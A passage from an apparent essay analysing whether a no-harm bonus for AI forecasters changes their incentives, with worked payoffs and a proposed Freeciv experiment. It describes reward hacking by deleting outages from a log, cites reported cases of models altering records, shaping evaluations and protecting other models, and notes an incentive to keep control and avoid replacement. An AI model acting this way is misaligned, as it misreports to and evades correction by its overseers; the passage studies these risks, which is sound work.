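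All this evidence concerns rule-breaking, cheating and sabotage. It supports the idea that a model might change an event to suit its forecast, but gives no estimate of how often this would happen. It also doesn't show that a bonus would lead models to prevent harm instead.

### A reward is not yet a goal

A model trained on a payoff may not pursue that payoff once training is over. Sempere and Lawsen borrow two terms for this from AI safety research. Outer alignment means choosing an objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations unlike its training. A no-harm bonus changes the objective, so it can help only with outer alignment.

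If the bonus is paid whenever the outage log is empty, and the log is always right during training, a system that tries to prevent outages earns the same rewards as one that tries to keep the log empty, so training doesn't favor either one. They behave differently only when they can edit the log. A system that has cut the risk to 10% has an expected payoff of 1.81 under the full bonus rule, but it would get 2 every time by deleting any outage from the log and reporting 0%.

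The model might also learn a habit with no clear aim behind it. For example, a system that controls a dam could learn to open the sluice gates whenever its forecast passes 20%. If the valley below was always empty in training, this habit would earn high rewards, but it would drown people if the valley was later occupied.

Some models already seem to act on motives that nobody gave them. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that went against a user's instructions to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. Its case studies include an agent that altered records. A larger bonus may have no effect on such a model, since the model isn't pursuing the bonus.

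If the bonus works as intended, it raises a different concern, because it gives the forecaster a stake in whether the dam holds. A model trained on past questions has no such stake, since it has been rewarded only for being right. Reinforcement with a no-harm bonus selects for systems that are good at keeping the dam standing, by whatever means work. Having more control over the dam and remaining in charge of it both help with that. A system that collects a bonus every month would lose future bonuses if it were replaced, even by a better system.

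The reply is that a forecaster that learns from events it can influence has a stake in them even without the bonus. Under the plain Brier reward, when it reports a probability above 50%, it gains if the harm happens. It also gains from having more control, because control makes events easier to predict. The bonus directs these existing incentives towards prevention.

That reply is right about the direction of the incentive but omits its size. In the running example, the best option earns 0.16 more than the worst under the Brier reward and 0.81 more with the full bonus, so the system has five times as much to gain from controlling the risk. For a system that can already act and already learns from the results, that increase seems acceptable, since the alternative is a reward that favours causing the harm. For a system that only answers questions and learns from past ones, the developer would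 have to start training it on live outcomes before the bonus could have any effect, and that training would create the problem the bonus is supposed to solve.

Developers could test much of this in a game. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute study causal forecasts with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. A developer could use the same method to compare payoffs, training one copy of a model on the Brier reward and another on the Brier reward plus the bonus. Both copies would forecast the loss of a city that they could defend or betray, and the developer would replay the same position with each. With about 60 replays per copy, the developer would have an 80% chance of telling a 30% risk from a 10% risk. The developer could then give both copies an ability they never had in training,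 such as rewriting the game's record of which cities fell.
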